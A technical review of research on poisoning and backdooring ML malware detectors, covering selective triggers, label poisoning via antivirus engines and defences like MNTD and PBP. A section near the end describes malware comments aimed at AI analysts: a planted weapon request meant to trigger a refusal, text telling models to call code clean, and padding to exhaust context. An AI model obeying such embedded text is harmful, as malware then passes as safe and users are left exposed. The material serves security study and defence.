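The most effective triggers were again the easiest to find, but an attacker no longer has to give up much effectiveness to hide a trigger. On EMBER2024, a trigger made of values that often occur together let 99% of the marked malware pass, and the isolation forest found only a tenth of the marked files. The other two cleaning methods showed a similar pattern, although clustering found 27% to 44% of the files with the better-hidden triggers.

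The choice of benign files mattered even more on EMBER2024. When Utomo and colleagues marked random benign files instead of ones that resemble malware, no rule let more than 18% of the malware pass. They changed only feature values and built no working programs. They also did not report how much malware would pass after a vendor cleaned the data and retrained the detector, so the table shows only how strong and how visible each trigger is.

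### A second check for unusual files

Vendors can also use a drift detector, a separate model that flags files unlike the training data for analysts to inspect. Marked malware then gets through only if the malware detector classifies it as benign and the drift detector does not flag it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this combination on Windows and Android files. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data. In most tests, malware failed to pass if it ranked among the 500 most unusual files.

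Some of the drift detectors used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Adding more marked files sometimes lowered the attack's overall success against these detectors. Yang and colleagues think this happens because the autoencoder, which has to keep many similar marked files distinguishable, runs out of room near the centre of the benign files and moves files with the trigger farther away, where they look unusual.

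The measurements support this only for some models. In one small autoencoder, the average distance of marked Windows malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 when the number of marked files increased from 100 to 1,000. In a larger one, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59.

Poisoning also contributed little in some of these tests. The strongest Windows trigger got all the marked malware past the detector before any poisoning, so it worked as an evasion attack on its own. With a 50-feature Android trigger, poisoning raised the share of marked malware that passed from 72% to 88%.

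A drift detector may also help the attacker. In Yang and colleagues' scenario, the vendor adds the most unusual new files to the training set after analysts confirm their labels. Tian and colleagues found that the benign files least like other benign software were the most useful for carrying a trigger, so a drift detector could select those files for training. Neither group tested this.

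## A backdoor that protects one attacker's malware

The backdoor that Severi and colleagues planted lets any malware pass if it carries the trigger, but a malware author has little reason to protect anyone else's programs. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that such a broad backdoor is also easier to find, and they designed one that works for a single malware family. With only 100 benign apps carrying the trigger in the training data, the detector missed 93% of the apps with the trigger from one chosen family, but only 9% of other malware with the same trigger. The results were less consistent when they built the triggers from working code.

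### Why a broad backdoor is easier to find

Yang and colleagues first tested whether MNTD, a program that inspects a finished model for backdoors, could detect Severi and colleagues' attack. To use MNTD, a defender trains thousands of practice detectors, half of them clean and half with backdoors that respond to random triggers. The defender then gives them all the same artificial inputs and trains another model to tell from their outputs which ones have a backdoor. MNTD can also adjust the inputs to make the outputs of clean and backdoored detectors easier to tell apart.

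MNTD's AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored detector as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Against Severi and colleagues' attack, MNTD's AUC was 0.92 on Windows detectors and 0.86 on Android detectors.

### The selective objective

Let f be the detector without poisoning, f* the poisoned detector and m the trigger. Writing x + m for a file x with the trigger added, the attacker wants:

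- f*(x + m) = benign, if x belongs to the chosen family
- f*(x + m) = malicious, if x is any other malware
- f*(x + m) = benign, if x is benign
- f*(x) = f(x), for every file without the trigger

A backdoor in a detector that only adds up weights often cannot meet the first two goals together. In the invented app detector, the downloaders score 1.4, the text-fraud apps 1.3 and the root-access apps 1.9, and the threshold is 1.0. A trigger with a weight of −0.5 lowers the downloaders to 0.9, but it also lowers the text-fraud apps to 0.8. Any trigger strong enough to get the downloaders past the detector will also let the text-fraud apps through, because they score lower to begin with.

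A neural network can combine features. For example, one of its units could lower the score by 0.5 only when an app contains both the trigger and the name of the downloaders' server. Marked downloaders would then score 0.9 and pass, while marked text-fraud apps would still score 1.3. The attack gets its name from the way the trigger and the family's own features fit together, like two pieces of a puzzle. The attacker does not have to work out which of the family's features the network combines with the trigger, as long as the family's files resemble each other.

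To find a trigger, Yang and colleagues minimise

λ₁ L(T) + λ₂ L(R) + λ₃ L(B) + λ₄ |m|

L(T), L(R) and L(B) measure how far the detector's verdicts are from the ones the attacker wants on marked files from the chosen family (T), the remaining malware (R) and benign files (B). The last term, |m|, is the number of features in the trigger, so including it favours small triggers. The λs set the importance of each goal. Yang and colleagues made λ₁ five times as large as λ₂ and λ₃, because an attacker can tolerate protecting some other malware by accident.

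These errors depend on the poisoned detector, but the attacker cannot poison a detector without a trigger. The algorithm therefore alternates between improving the trigger for the attacker's own copy of the detector and retraining that copy on benign files with the new trigger. The attacker then discards the copy and submits only the marked benign files, as in other clean-label attacks. Those files don't identify the malware family to protect, so the selectivity has to come from the choice of trigger.

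### Triggers made from benign code

Severi and colleagues' Android triggers used only permissions and hardware declarations, which make up 309 of this detector's 10,000 features. Yang and colleagues wanted a wider choice, partly because it gives a defender more possible triggers to search. They took code from benign apps to produce the features they needed, and found suitable code for 2,171 features. The added code does not affect how the app runs, which they checked by running malware in Android emulators.

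A realistic piece of code usually produces features besides the intended ones. The algorithm picks the pieces with the fewest of these side effects, but the extra features can still make a trigger much larger than planned. One planned trigger of 34 features grew to 147 in working code, while the average app has only about 50.

### Results on Android apps

The experiments used 149,534 apps dating from January 2015 to October 2016, taken from AndroZoo, a large public collection. Of these, 134,759 were benign and 14,775 were malware from 400 families. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on two thirds of the apps and tested it on the rest. The 100 marked apps made up 0.1% of the training data.

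The table shows the share of marked malware that passed for each of ten families. The "features only" results come from changing the numbers the detector received. Yang and colleagues counted only malware that a clean detector caught without the trigger.

| Chosen family | Apps | Features only: chosen family | Features only: other malware | Trigger size in working code | Working code: chosen family | Working code: other malware |
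|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 98% | 18% | 6 | 88% | 4% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 93% | 9% | 6 | 79% | 4% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 98% | 23% | 31 | 93% | 13% |
| Anydown | 188 | 96% | 14% | 32 | 69% | 29% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95% | 50% | 53 | 92% | 42% |
| Cussul | 117 | 92% | 66% | 66 | 89% | 63% |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 97% | 41% | 73 | 100% | 92% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74% | 12% | 80 | 100% | 99% |
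| Youmi | 65 | 80% | 48% | 98 | 93% | 88% |
| Adwo | 60 | 81% | 28% | 147 | 97% | 91% |

The backdoors hardly affected the detection of unmarked apps. The F1 score was 92.6% for a clean detector and between 91.2% and 92.8% for the poisoned ones. Marked benign apps almost never raised a false alarm.

Yang and colleagues count the attack with working code as selective for six of the ten families. They include Cussul, even though its trigger also let 63% of other malware pass. Only the triggers for Plankton, Leadbolt and Mobisec had a high success rate for the chosen family and little effect on other malware. The attack was not selective for the four families with the largest triggers. Penalising features with many side effects reduced the share of other malware that passed with Adwo's trigger from 91% to 59%, but it also reduced the share of Adwo apps that passed from 97% to 87%.

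Some families are harder to single out because they look like other malware. Yang and colleagues trained a simple model to separate each of four families from the rest, and it made far larger errors for Cussul and Tencentprotect than for Mobisec and Leadbolt. Airpush was difficult because its apps have so many malicious features that a small trigger often couldn't outweigh them. Adjusting the λs raised the attack's success rate for Airpush in the features-only test from 74% to 91%, but it also raised the share of other malware that passed from 12% to 42%.

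The backdoor was less selective in a brief test on Windows programs. Yang and colleagues chose ten families from BODMAS, a collection of about 134,000 files, and changed only feature values. After they adjusted the settings for four families, the detector missed 77% to 100% of the chosen family's marked files, but also 27% to 73% of other marked malware.

### How much did the poisoning contribute?

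The published results do not include the share of marked malware that would pass a clean detector. This comparison matters because a trigger made of benign features can work partly as evasion, as the combined triggers did in Tian and colleagues' tests. A backdoor search on the clean Android detectors found sets of about 21 added features that led to a "benign" verdict more than 99% of the time. The triggers in the features-only tests had between 17 and 47 features.

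Poisoning mattered in at least some cases. When the vendor used a different type of model, raising the share of marked apps from 0.1% to 0.5% while keeping the trigger the same size increased the success rate for Leadbolt from 20% to 76%. The poisoning's contribution to the main results remains unknown.

### Tests with four backdoor detectors

Yang and colleagues found no backdoor defence designed for malware detectors, so they tried four existing ones built for other kinds of models. For comparison, they planted a broad backdoor that let 99.98% of marked malware pass. The table gives results for the features-only attack on Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect.

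| Method | What it examines | Broad backdoor | Selective backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | the finished detector | AUC 0.96 | AUC 0.52 to 0.55 |
| STRIP | each incoming file | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Activation clustering | the training data | not reported | no clear difference from clean data |
| Neural Cleanse | the finished detector | not reported | no clear difference from a clean detector |

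STRIP mixes a suspicious file's features with those of many clean files. If the verdict stays the same in nearly every mixture, a trigger is probably forcing it. Yang and colleagues think STRIP struggles with app features because each app has few of them, so mixing two apps produces combinations the detector has never seen. A selective trigger also does not force the verdict on its own. When set to wrongly flag 15% of clean files, STRIP missed about a third of the files with the broad trigger and about 90% of those with a selective one.

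In activation clustering, two groups of very different sizes within a class are a sign of poisoning. The method flagged the malware class every time, although the attackers had not altered that class, and it flagged the benign class in two of three clean detectors. Yang and colleagues give three likely reasons why the method fails: it is designed for poisoned files with false labels, the selective trigger may leave weaker traces in the network, and ordinary apps within a class already differ greatly.

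For each possible verdict, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that makes a detector give every file that verdict. It then looks for a verdict whose trigger is unusually small. With only two verdicts, it has too little to compare. For "benign", it found triggers of 21 features in the clean detectors and 20 to 28 in the poisoned ones.

The search also assumes that a trigger works on nearly all malware. Leadbolt makes up only 1.4% of the malware in the collection, and its trigger, when implemented in working code, let 4% of other malware pass. If the search tried exactly the right trigger on randomly chosen malware, only about 5% would pass, and the search would probably discard the trigger.

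MNTD also failed against triggers in working code, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52. It did no better than guessing even when Yang and colleagues gave it a list of the 2,171 features the attacker could use.

### Is selectivity the reason?

Yang and colleagues attribute the improved stealth mainly to selectivity, but their comparisons changed several things at once. In the MNTD test on Android, they ran Severi and colleagues' attack with 4% marked training data and an 80-feature trigger, because only 34% of marked malware got past the detector with 0.1% marked data and a 30-feature trigger. The selective attack used one fortieth as many marked apps, which should change the detector less whether or not the backdoor is selective.

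MNTD missed some backdoors whose triggers were not very selective. Cussul's features-only trigger let 66% of other malware pass, and MNTD still did not detect the backdoor. In a harder test where the attacker knew less about the detector, two triggers let more than 80% of other malware pass, and MNTD rated the poisoned detectors as less suspicious than the clean ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that moderate selectivity is enough to evade MNTD, and they attribute the last result to differences between the practice detectors and the real one. The low poisoning rate could be another explanation. The paper does not report testing MNTD on the four triggers that lost their selectivity in working code, which would have helped to separate these effects.

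A broad backdoor can also need few marked files. Tian and colleagues planted one in a Windows detector by marking just 0.01% of the benign files, although Yang and colleagues argue that a narrow backdoor needs less poisoning because it changes the detector less.

A defender could search for a separate trigger in each malware family. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker could respond by dividing the family into smaller groups with different triggers, or by protecting only new versions that the vendor has not yet seen. They also suggest removing features that identify particular families, to make it harder for an attacker to target one family. They tested neither idea. A defender could also repair the detector without finding the trigger, which *PBP* (2024) tests against this attack.

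### Protecting a single file

In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) chose an even narrower target, a single malicious file. Using the EMBER collection of Windows programs, they added three extra sections to the benign files most similar to the chosen malware, and later to the malware itself. These sections act as the trigger and do not affect what the program does.

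The attack needed far more marked files than Yang and colleagues' did. The table gives the averages for 23,400 targeted files from 234 families.

| Targeted files still detected | Marked share, LightGBM | Clean accuracy, LightGBM | Marked share, neural network | Clean accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 97.85% | 3.7% | 95.42% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 97.54% | 5.2% | 95.26% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 97.12% | 7.5% | 94.91% |

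For a training set of 600,000 files, complete success would require about 52,000 marked files against LightGBM and 45,000 against the neural network. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a popular code library, so that other developers would spread it in their own software. The attack also worked with randomly chosen benign files, though less well. In a test with real WannaCry malware, the poisoned models missed every marked copy when 8% of the training data was marked.

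The evidence that this backdoor protects only one file is weak. Shapira and colleagues showed that the detector still caught malware without the trigger, including other members of the same family. They did not report the result of adding the three sections to other malware. The trigger may work for many programs, in which case the attack is narrow only because the attacker adds the trigger to a single file.

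Shapira and colleagues' tests show why checking each family separately is not enough. They stored 20 files from each family and raised an alarm if retraining lowered the detection rate for any family by more than 20 percentage points. This caught about 99% of attacks designed to make a detector miss an entire family, with hardly any false alarms, but almost none of the single-file attacks. Lowering the limit to five points caught 73% of the single-file attacks on LightGBM but also raised an alarm in 70% of cases without an attack. The same check should fail against Yang and colleagues' backdoor, because the stored files do not contain the trigger.

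Shapira and colleagues also tried to detect the marked malware itself. An autoencoder detected 16% of it while flagging 1.3% of clean files. A method that flags files for which the neural network's predictions are uncertain detected 57%, but also flagged 20% of clean files.

### When the attacker knows less

In the main tests, Yang and colleagues gave the attacker the vendor's full training data and the same type of model. The next table shows the results without these advantages. Each cell gives the share of marked malware that passed the detector, first for the chosen family and then for other malware. SVM stands for support vector machine, the method Drebin uses, and SecSVM is a version that spreads its weights more evenly over the features to resist manipulation.

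| Vendor's model | Attacker's share of the training data | Marked training apps | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same neural network | 100% | 0.1% | 98% / 23% | 93% / 9% | 95% / 50% |
| Same neural network | 10% | 0.1% | 95% / 19% | 75% / 2% | 49% / 22% |
| SVM | 100% | 0.1% | 92% / 8% | 20% / 6% | 13% / 5% |
| SVM | 100% | 0.5% | 100% / 54% | 76% / 46% | 80% / 45% |
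| SecSVM | 100% | 5% | 98% / 71% | 95% / 62% | 88% / 72% |
| SVM, trigger in working code | 30% | 0.5% | 100% / 81% | 84% / 32% | 99% / 85% |

An attacker who does not know the vendor's model can compensate by marking more apps, but the backdoor then protects much more malware from other attackers. This fits the invented example, in which a detector that only adds up weights could not separate two families with similar scores. Using SecSVM as a defence would worsen detection, because even without an attack its F1 score was only 83.7%, compared with 92.6% for the neural network.

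### New variants and retraining

A selective trigger works only while new versions of the malware keep enough of the family's old features. Yang and colleagues designed triggers on apps from 2015 and 2016 and tested them on variants from 2017 to 2020. They found recent variants for eight of the ten families and again counted only those the detector caught without the trigger. With the trigger added, between 66% and 89% of the variants evaded the detector in seven families, and 48% did in Adwo, whose newer variants have many malicious features.

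Yang and colleagues tested these variants on the same poisoned detector without retraining it. The test therefore shows that a trigger can outlast changes in the malware, but a vendor would have updated the detector many times in those years. By training on new samples of the family, the detector could learn to recognise features that outweigh the trigger. In another test, Yang and colleagues added about two thirds of the chosen family's unmarked apps to the training data, correctly labelled as malicious. At least 88% of marked apps still passed for all three families tested. However, all these apps came from the same two years, and the detector was trained on them and the marked apps together, not updated with them later.

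Newer studies by Xin and colleagues and by Yang, Lie and Papernot (a different group from the one behind *Jigsaw Puzzle*) more closely match how vendors update their detectors, but neither tested a backdoor that protects only one malware family.

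## False antivirus labels and the VirusTotal incident

Unlike a clean-label attacker, who has to work with correct labels, an attacker who can make antivirus scanners mislabel files doesn't need a trigger, because a detector trained on the wrong labels may misclassify the attacker's original malware. The closest thing to a real case dates from 2020. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They found that someone had uploaded many samples of it to a malware-sharing platform within a short time. MITRE lists the case in ATLAS as "VirusTotal Poisoning".

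The samples contained equivalent text strings, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. McAfee's researchers discovered that someone had turned one original file into many variants with a tool that rewrites a program's code. According to ATLAS, most of the variants would not run, yet several antivirus vendors began to classify them as the ransomware.

ATLAS also states that the variants poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models to identify this family. This claim is much harder to verify because the entry names no affected detector, gives no measurements from before and after the uploads, and cites no references. It lists the attacker as unknown. The uploads could have been an attempt at poisoning, a test of the tool against scanners, or an attempt to waste analysts' time.

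Even if vendors trained on the variants, doing so may not have helped the ransomware's authors. A detector that learns from broken copies labelled as ransomware could raise more false alarms, or it could become better at recognising rewritten versions of the working ransomware. The entry gives no evidence that working ransomware passed as benign.

In their taxonomy for NIST (2025), Vassilev and colleagues write that the uploads were meant to cause the ransomware family to be misclassified, but the ATLAS entry they cite does not establish this motive. They also describe VirusTotal as a classification system that updates itself on new samples, but the models that learn from such samples belong to vendors and researchers.

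In NIST's other example from security software, attackers with a clearer motive sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, but a system that keeps learning from public submissions gives outsiders that control.

### Why a few bytes can change a label

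The 2020 incident leaves open whether false labels from scanners can make a detector miss chosen malware. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tested this with an attack called Bi-Iocane. (They are a different group from the researchers behind *Jigsaw Puzzle* and from those who studied drift detectors.)

Bi-Iocane exploits a difference between antivirus engines and learned detectors. Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, so a short sequence of bytes can decide their verdict, while learned detectors usually combine evidence from the whole file. A small change to a file can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the features that a learned detector receives.

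In the invented app detector, a downloader scores 1.4 because it contacts a certain server and reads the phone's identifier. Suppose antivirus engines recognise it by a short byte sequence unrelated to either feature. A copy without that sequence still scores 1.4, but the engines label it benign. Training on such copies lowers the weights for both features. Many correctly labelled apps also read the identifier and push its weight back up, but only downloaders contact the server, so the server's weight stays low. Eventually the detector misses the original downloader too. Each false label also changes the weights more than a correct one would, because training adjusts them more when a label contradicts the detector's estimate.

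Yang and colleagues measured how easily labels change on 13 antivirus engines. Changing about nine bytes in every million reversed an engine's verdict on an average of 91% of malware files (83% to 99% across the engines). Making benign files look malicious required larger changes, about 0.13% of the file, and worked on ten of the 13 engines, with an average success rate of 86% on those ten.

### Sixty targets and eight detectors

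The researchers used 241,070 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and set aside 70% for training. Of their eight detectors, some used prepared statistics like those in EMBER, others read raw bytes, file structure, program instructions or the connections between a program's functions, and two treated the file as an image. The attacker only had to be able to submit files to the antivirus engines and see their verdicts, and did not need to know anything about the detectors.

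The targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign programs that the detectors originally classified correctly. For each target, the researchers created an altered copy with a false label and added slightly different versions of it to the training data. They then retrained the detectors from scratch and tested them on the unaltered targets.

The table shows the average results when the labels came from all 13 engines. A file counted as benign only if every engine classified it as harmless.

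| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data, one target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Malicious targets that passed | Benign targets flagged | All targets misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
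| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.1% |

When the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone, the highest success rate was 97.9%. Yang and colleagues think benign targets were harder to attack with 13 engines because the altered copies needed larger changes, which made them less similar to the originals.

Individual detectors did not always follow the trend. One that reads raw bytes misclassified 97% of the targets with 25 poisoned files per target, 70% with 50, and 87% with 100. Adding poisoned files should not weaken the attack that much, so chance differences between training runs probably affect the results.

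### The total budget

Yang and colleagues summarise their main result as a success rate of 92.08% with a poisoning budget of 0.06% per target. But they attacked all 60 targets at once, so roughly one in 28 of the detectors' training files was poisoned. The paper gives the total as 3.711%, but its own formula and the dataset's size imply about 3.4%, with 6,000 poisoned files added to about 168,700 clean ones.

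The evidence for a total budget of 0.06% comes from separate single-target tests on only two programs, a copy of the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 poisoned files, all eight detectors misclassified both targets, whether the labels came from Defender or from all 13 engines. With five poisoned files, four of the eight detectors missed WannaCry.

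An attacker would also need more files to poison a large vendor's training set if the necessary share stayed the same. For the 2.6 million training files in EMBER2024, 0.06% is about 1,560 files per target. The number needed may depend more on how many similar, correctly labelled files the vendor has than on the size of its collection, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the attack. The average F1 score across the eight detectors was 97.43% without poisoning and at worst 97.28% with it, a loss of 0.15 percentage points. Individual detectors lost up to about half a point. The test set had about 48,200 files, so misclassifying all 60 targets would alone lower accuracy by only 0.12 points.

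The antivirus engines still detected the original malware, because only the altered copies had false labels. A product that combines the poisoned detector with up-to-date signatures could therefore still catch the target, which limits what the attacker gains. The attack would be more useful against a product that relies on the learned detector alone.

The 30 malicious targets also came from the test set, so the training data did not include the originals with their correct labels. A vendor that already had the original, or many close relatives, might be harder to mislead.

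### Six defences and one missing test

Yang and colleagues tried six defences against the largest attack. Five rank training files by how suspicious they look, and the researchers removed the most suspicious 5% of each class before retraining. The sixth, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

With labels from 13 engines, the defences reduced the attack's success rate from 92.08% to between 82.14% and 86.67%. Loss-based filtering, which looks for files with abnormal errors during training, was the strongest. Its reported average of 82.14% differs slightly from the 82.9% average of the results for the eight detectors, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.

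About 3,000 poisoned files were falsely labeled "benign". The filters discarded 5% of the files with that label, or about 4,400 files, which would have been enough to stop the attack completely if they had ranked the files correctly. But the poisoned files looked much like ordinary ones, so the filters discarded many clean files instead.

The voting defence was limited because it used only five models, so 100 poisoned files could reach all five parts of the training data, about 20 in each. If the data were split into more than 200 parts, 100 poisoned files could affect only a minority of the models, but each model would learn from fewer than 900 files and would probably be much less accurate.

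The attack's most obvious weakness is that the poisoned files for each target are near-copies of one program, and none of the six defences directly addresses this. Yang and colleagues recommend that vendors identify very similar files and limit their number or their influence on training. Joyce and colleagues already removed near-duplicates from EMBER2024 for other reasons. An attacker could vary the copies more, but larger changes would also move them away from the target and might weaken the attack. This defence needs testing before the success rates can be applied to vendors that remove duplicates.

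The researchers also advise vendors to record where each file came from and to treat public submissions differently from trusted collections. They recommend further checks, such as running the file in a sandbox, when engines disagree on a file or its labels change suddenly. Yang and colleagues did not test these measures either.

### What the VirusTotal test confirmed

Yang and colleagues ran the 13 engines on their own computers. To test the method on many more scanners, they submitted 30 altered benign programs and 30 altered malicious ones to VirusTotal, along with the originals.

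| Files | Average detections before | Average detections after | Likely label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 25.90 | malicious |
| Malicious | 52.40 | 29.43 | malicious |

The test confirmed that an attacker can get benign files labelled malicious. An average of almost 26 detections is far above the thresholds dataset builders commonly use, including the five required for EMBER2024.

It did not confirm that malware can be made to receive a benign label, which is what a malware author would usually want. The altered malware lost 23 detections on average, but the 29 that remained were still far too many for a benign label. To get a benign label under the EMBER2024 rule, an attacker would have to evade every scanner a month or more after the file first appeared, including any that had updated its signatures since.

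Yang and colleagues estimate that defeating about 70 engines would require changing only 0.063% of a file, which might leave its features nearly intact. The estimate assumes that the changes needed for different engines add up and that the method works on engines they have not tested. They do not report how often all 13 engines they tested changed their verdict on the same malicious file. If the engines failed independently, the success rates for individual engines would imply that this happened for about 28% of malicious files. The true share may be higher, because antivirus verdicts are often correlated.

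The tests in which malware successfully passed as harmless therefore apply to vendors that take labels from one engine or a few. The danger remains unproven for vendors that use VirusTotal with a strict rule for benign files.

### False alarms can also hide malware

Labeling benign files as malicious, the confirmed direction of false labeling, mainly threatens software developers whose programs could trigger false alarms. But it can also make a detector miss malware, as *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) found with AndroVenom, an earlier attack on Android labels.

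AndroVenom takes a benign app and adds a small file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious. It places the file in a part of the app that common detectors ignore. The app's behaviour and features stay the same, but its label changes. Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, and scanners flagged all of them, with an average of 13 detections from 62 engines. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding the file. No scanner flagged any of these, so the added file must have caused the detections.

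To measure the effect on detectors, the researchers simulated the false labels in a collection of about 41,000 apps instead of uploading more files. The next table shows how much malware the detectors caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Drebin uses the features described earlier, while MaMaDroid and MalScan use the sequence and structure of an app's function calls.

| Features and model | No false labels | 1% of training apps falsely labelled | 10% falsely labelled |
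|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

The false labels raise the scores of some benign apps. To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the vendor must raise the threshold, and more malware falls below it. Most of the losses at 1% poisoning are small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of up to 13.5 points. The neural network's drop at 10% is much too large to be chance, but that level of poisoning would require more than 3,000 falsely labelled apps even in this modest collection. This is also a crude way to hide malware, because the attacker cannot choose which malware passes.

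Targeting one benign app took far fewer files. Lan and colleagues added five variants of TikTok with false labels, about 0.015% of the training set. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, four of the five detectors then flagged the original TikTok app in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. At the stricter 0.1% rate, the support vector machine never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants, but the two random forests flagged it in 80% to 90% of runs with only five. The researchers generated these variants as feature values, not as working apps.

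They also tested Deep k-NN, a defence that compares each training file's label with the labels of the most similar files. If most of those files have a different label, the defence treats the file as mislabelled. Variants of the same app defeat this check because they are similar to each other and share a false label.

With 100 variants and the 0.1% setting, one version of the defence stopped the boosted trees from flagging TikTok, but it also reduced their malware detection from 86.8% to 69.3%. At the 1% setting, the attack still succeeded every time against those trees.

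Rebuilding an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies could protect some well-known apps from this attack by using lists of trusted signatures. AndroVenom also depends on detectors ignoring the part of the app that holds the added file. Yang and colleagues designed Bi-Iocane to avoid that dependence and to work in both directions, but they tested it only on Windows programs.

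### Text written for AI analysts

Security companies increasingly use language models to help examine suspicious files, and researchers have documented malware authors trying to mislead these models. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used against a target in Ukraine to install a program that delivers further malware. The attackers put a request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. They apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

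ESET classifies this as a simple form of prompt injection, in which text in a language model's input interferes with the model's task. Attackers have tried similar tricks in software packages that developers download. One package contained instructions for AI models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can process at once.

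Cisco Talos, a security research group, tracks these attempts with CAIRN, a toolkit for finding and classifying malware that involves AI. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presented the toolkit in September. The following month, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reported on 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest of these families carried a comment telling AI models that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Talos later found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers.

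The best of these techniques steered the AI's analysis in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of test runs, so they are unreliable, but adding a comment takes an attacker almost no effort. The text must be readable to work, so defenders can search for it. Fetterman recommends building AI tools that treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

These attacks are evasion because they leave the language model's parameters unchanged. They could lead to poisoning if a vendor used the AI analyst's verdicts as labels for training another detector. A comment that caused the analyst to classify malware as harmless would then put a false label into the training data, much as Bi-Iocane does by changing a few bytes.

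## Removing a backdoor from a trained detector

A vendor that discovers it has trained on poisoned files can delete them and retrain, but it has to find them first. The isolation forest that Utomo and colleagues tested caught nearly every poisoned file with some triggers and almost none with others. A company that bought its detector does not have the training data. Either could try to repair the detector instead. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues at Vanderbilt University present a repair method in *PBP*, short for post-training backdoor purification. Before the repair, 83% to 100% of malware with the trigger got past their poisoned Android detectors. Afterwards 1% to 13% did, but the repaired detectors made more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary apps.

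### What the defender has

The defender has a detector that may contain a backdoor, full access to its parameters, and a small set of files with trustworthy labels. The defender does not know the trigger, the malware it protects, or how the attacker planted the backdoor, and cannot retrain the detector from scratch. A bank might be in this position if its analysts noticed that a detector it had bought kept classifying variants of known malware as safe.

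PBP changes the behaviour of individual neurons, so it works only on neural networks and not on detectors built from decision trees, such as the LightGBM detector that Joyce and colleagues trained for EMBER2024. The trusted files must be clean, include both malware and benign software, and resemble the original training data. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender can ensure the files are clean, for example by having a third party check the labels, and leave the effect of poisoned "trusted" files to future work.

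### How a backdoor shows up in neurons

A neuron's output for a particular file is called its activation. To find out which neurons carry a backdoor, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each neuron k in a poisoned detector f contributes to errors on marked malware:

ζ(k) = L(f) − L(f without k)

L is the detector's error on marked files, measured against their correct labels. If removing a neuron makes the error fall sharply, ζ is large and the neuron is important to the backdoor. The researchers examined the 20% of neurons in each layer with the highest ζ. In the poisoned detector, these neurons responded differently to the same malware with and without the trigger, and the difference grew from layer to layer. In a clean detector, they responded similarly to both.

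The slides for a 2025 talk on *PBP* compare a clean detector with a poisoned one. The clean detector missed 0.01% of marked malware, and the poisoned one missed 99.9%. Only the poisoned detector had clearly different activations for marked and unmarked malware.

A defender cannot calculate ζ, because that requires marked files. PBP therefore has to find the suspicious neurons indirectly.

### The repair, step by step

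The method uses batch normalisation, a common neural network component that rescales the values passing through a layer using their average and variance. The network stores running estimates of both during training, and marked training files affect these estimates. Suppose a neuron's value is 1 for ordinary files and 5 for marked ones. If 1% of the training files are marked, the stored average is 1.04 instead of 1, and the stored variance is 0.16 instead of 0.

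1. The defender trains a new network of the same design on the trusted files, starting from random weights. This practice network has to classify the files correctly and also imitate the internal statistics of the suspect detector.
2. The defender selects the 5% of weights in each layer that have the largest gradients during this training. These are the suspect weights. The practice network has then served its purpose, since the trusted files are too few to train a good detector from scratch.
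3. The defender adds random noise to all the weights of the original detector.
4. The defender fine-tunes the original detector on the trusted files, but regularly moves the suspect weights in the wrong direction.

In the first step, training minimises

L = L_class + α × L_align

L_class is the classification error. L_align adds up, over all layers, how far the averages and variances in the practice network are from those in the suspect detector. The number α sets the importance of the imitation. (The paper describes the suspect detector's statistics as the stored ones, but its formula can also be read as calculating them afresh from the trusted files, which would contain no direct trace of the marked files.)

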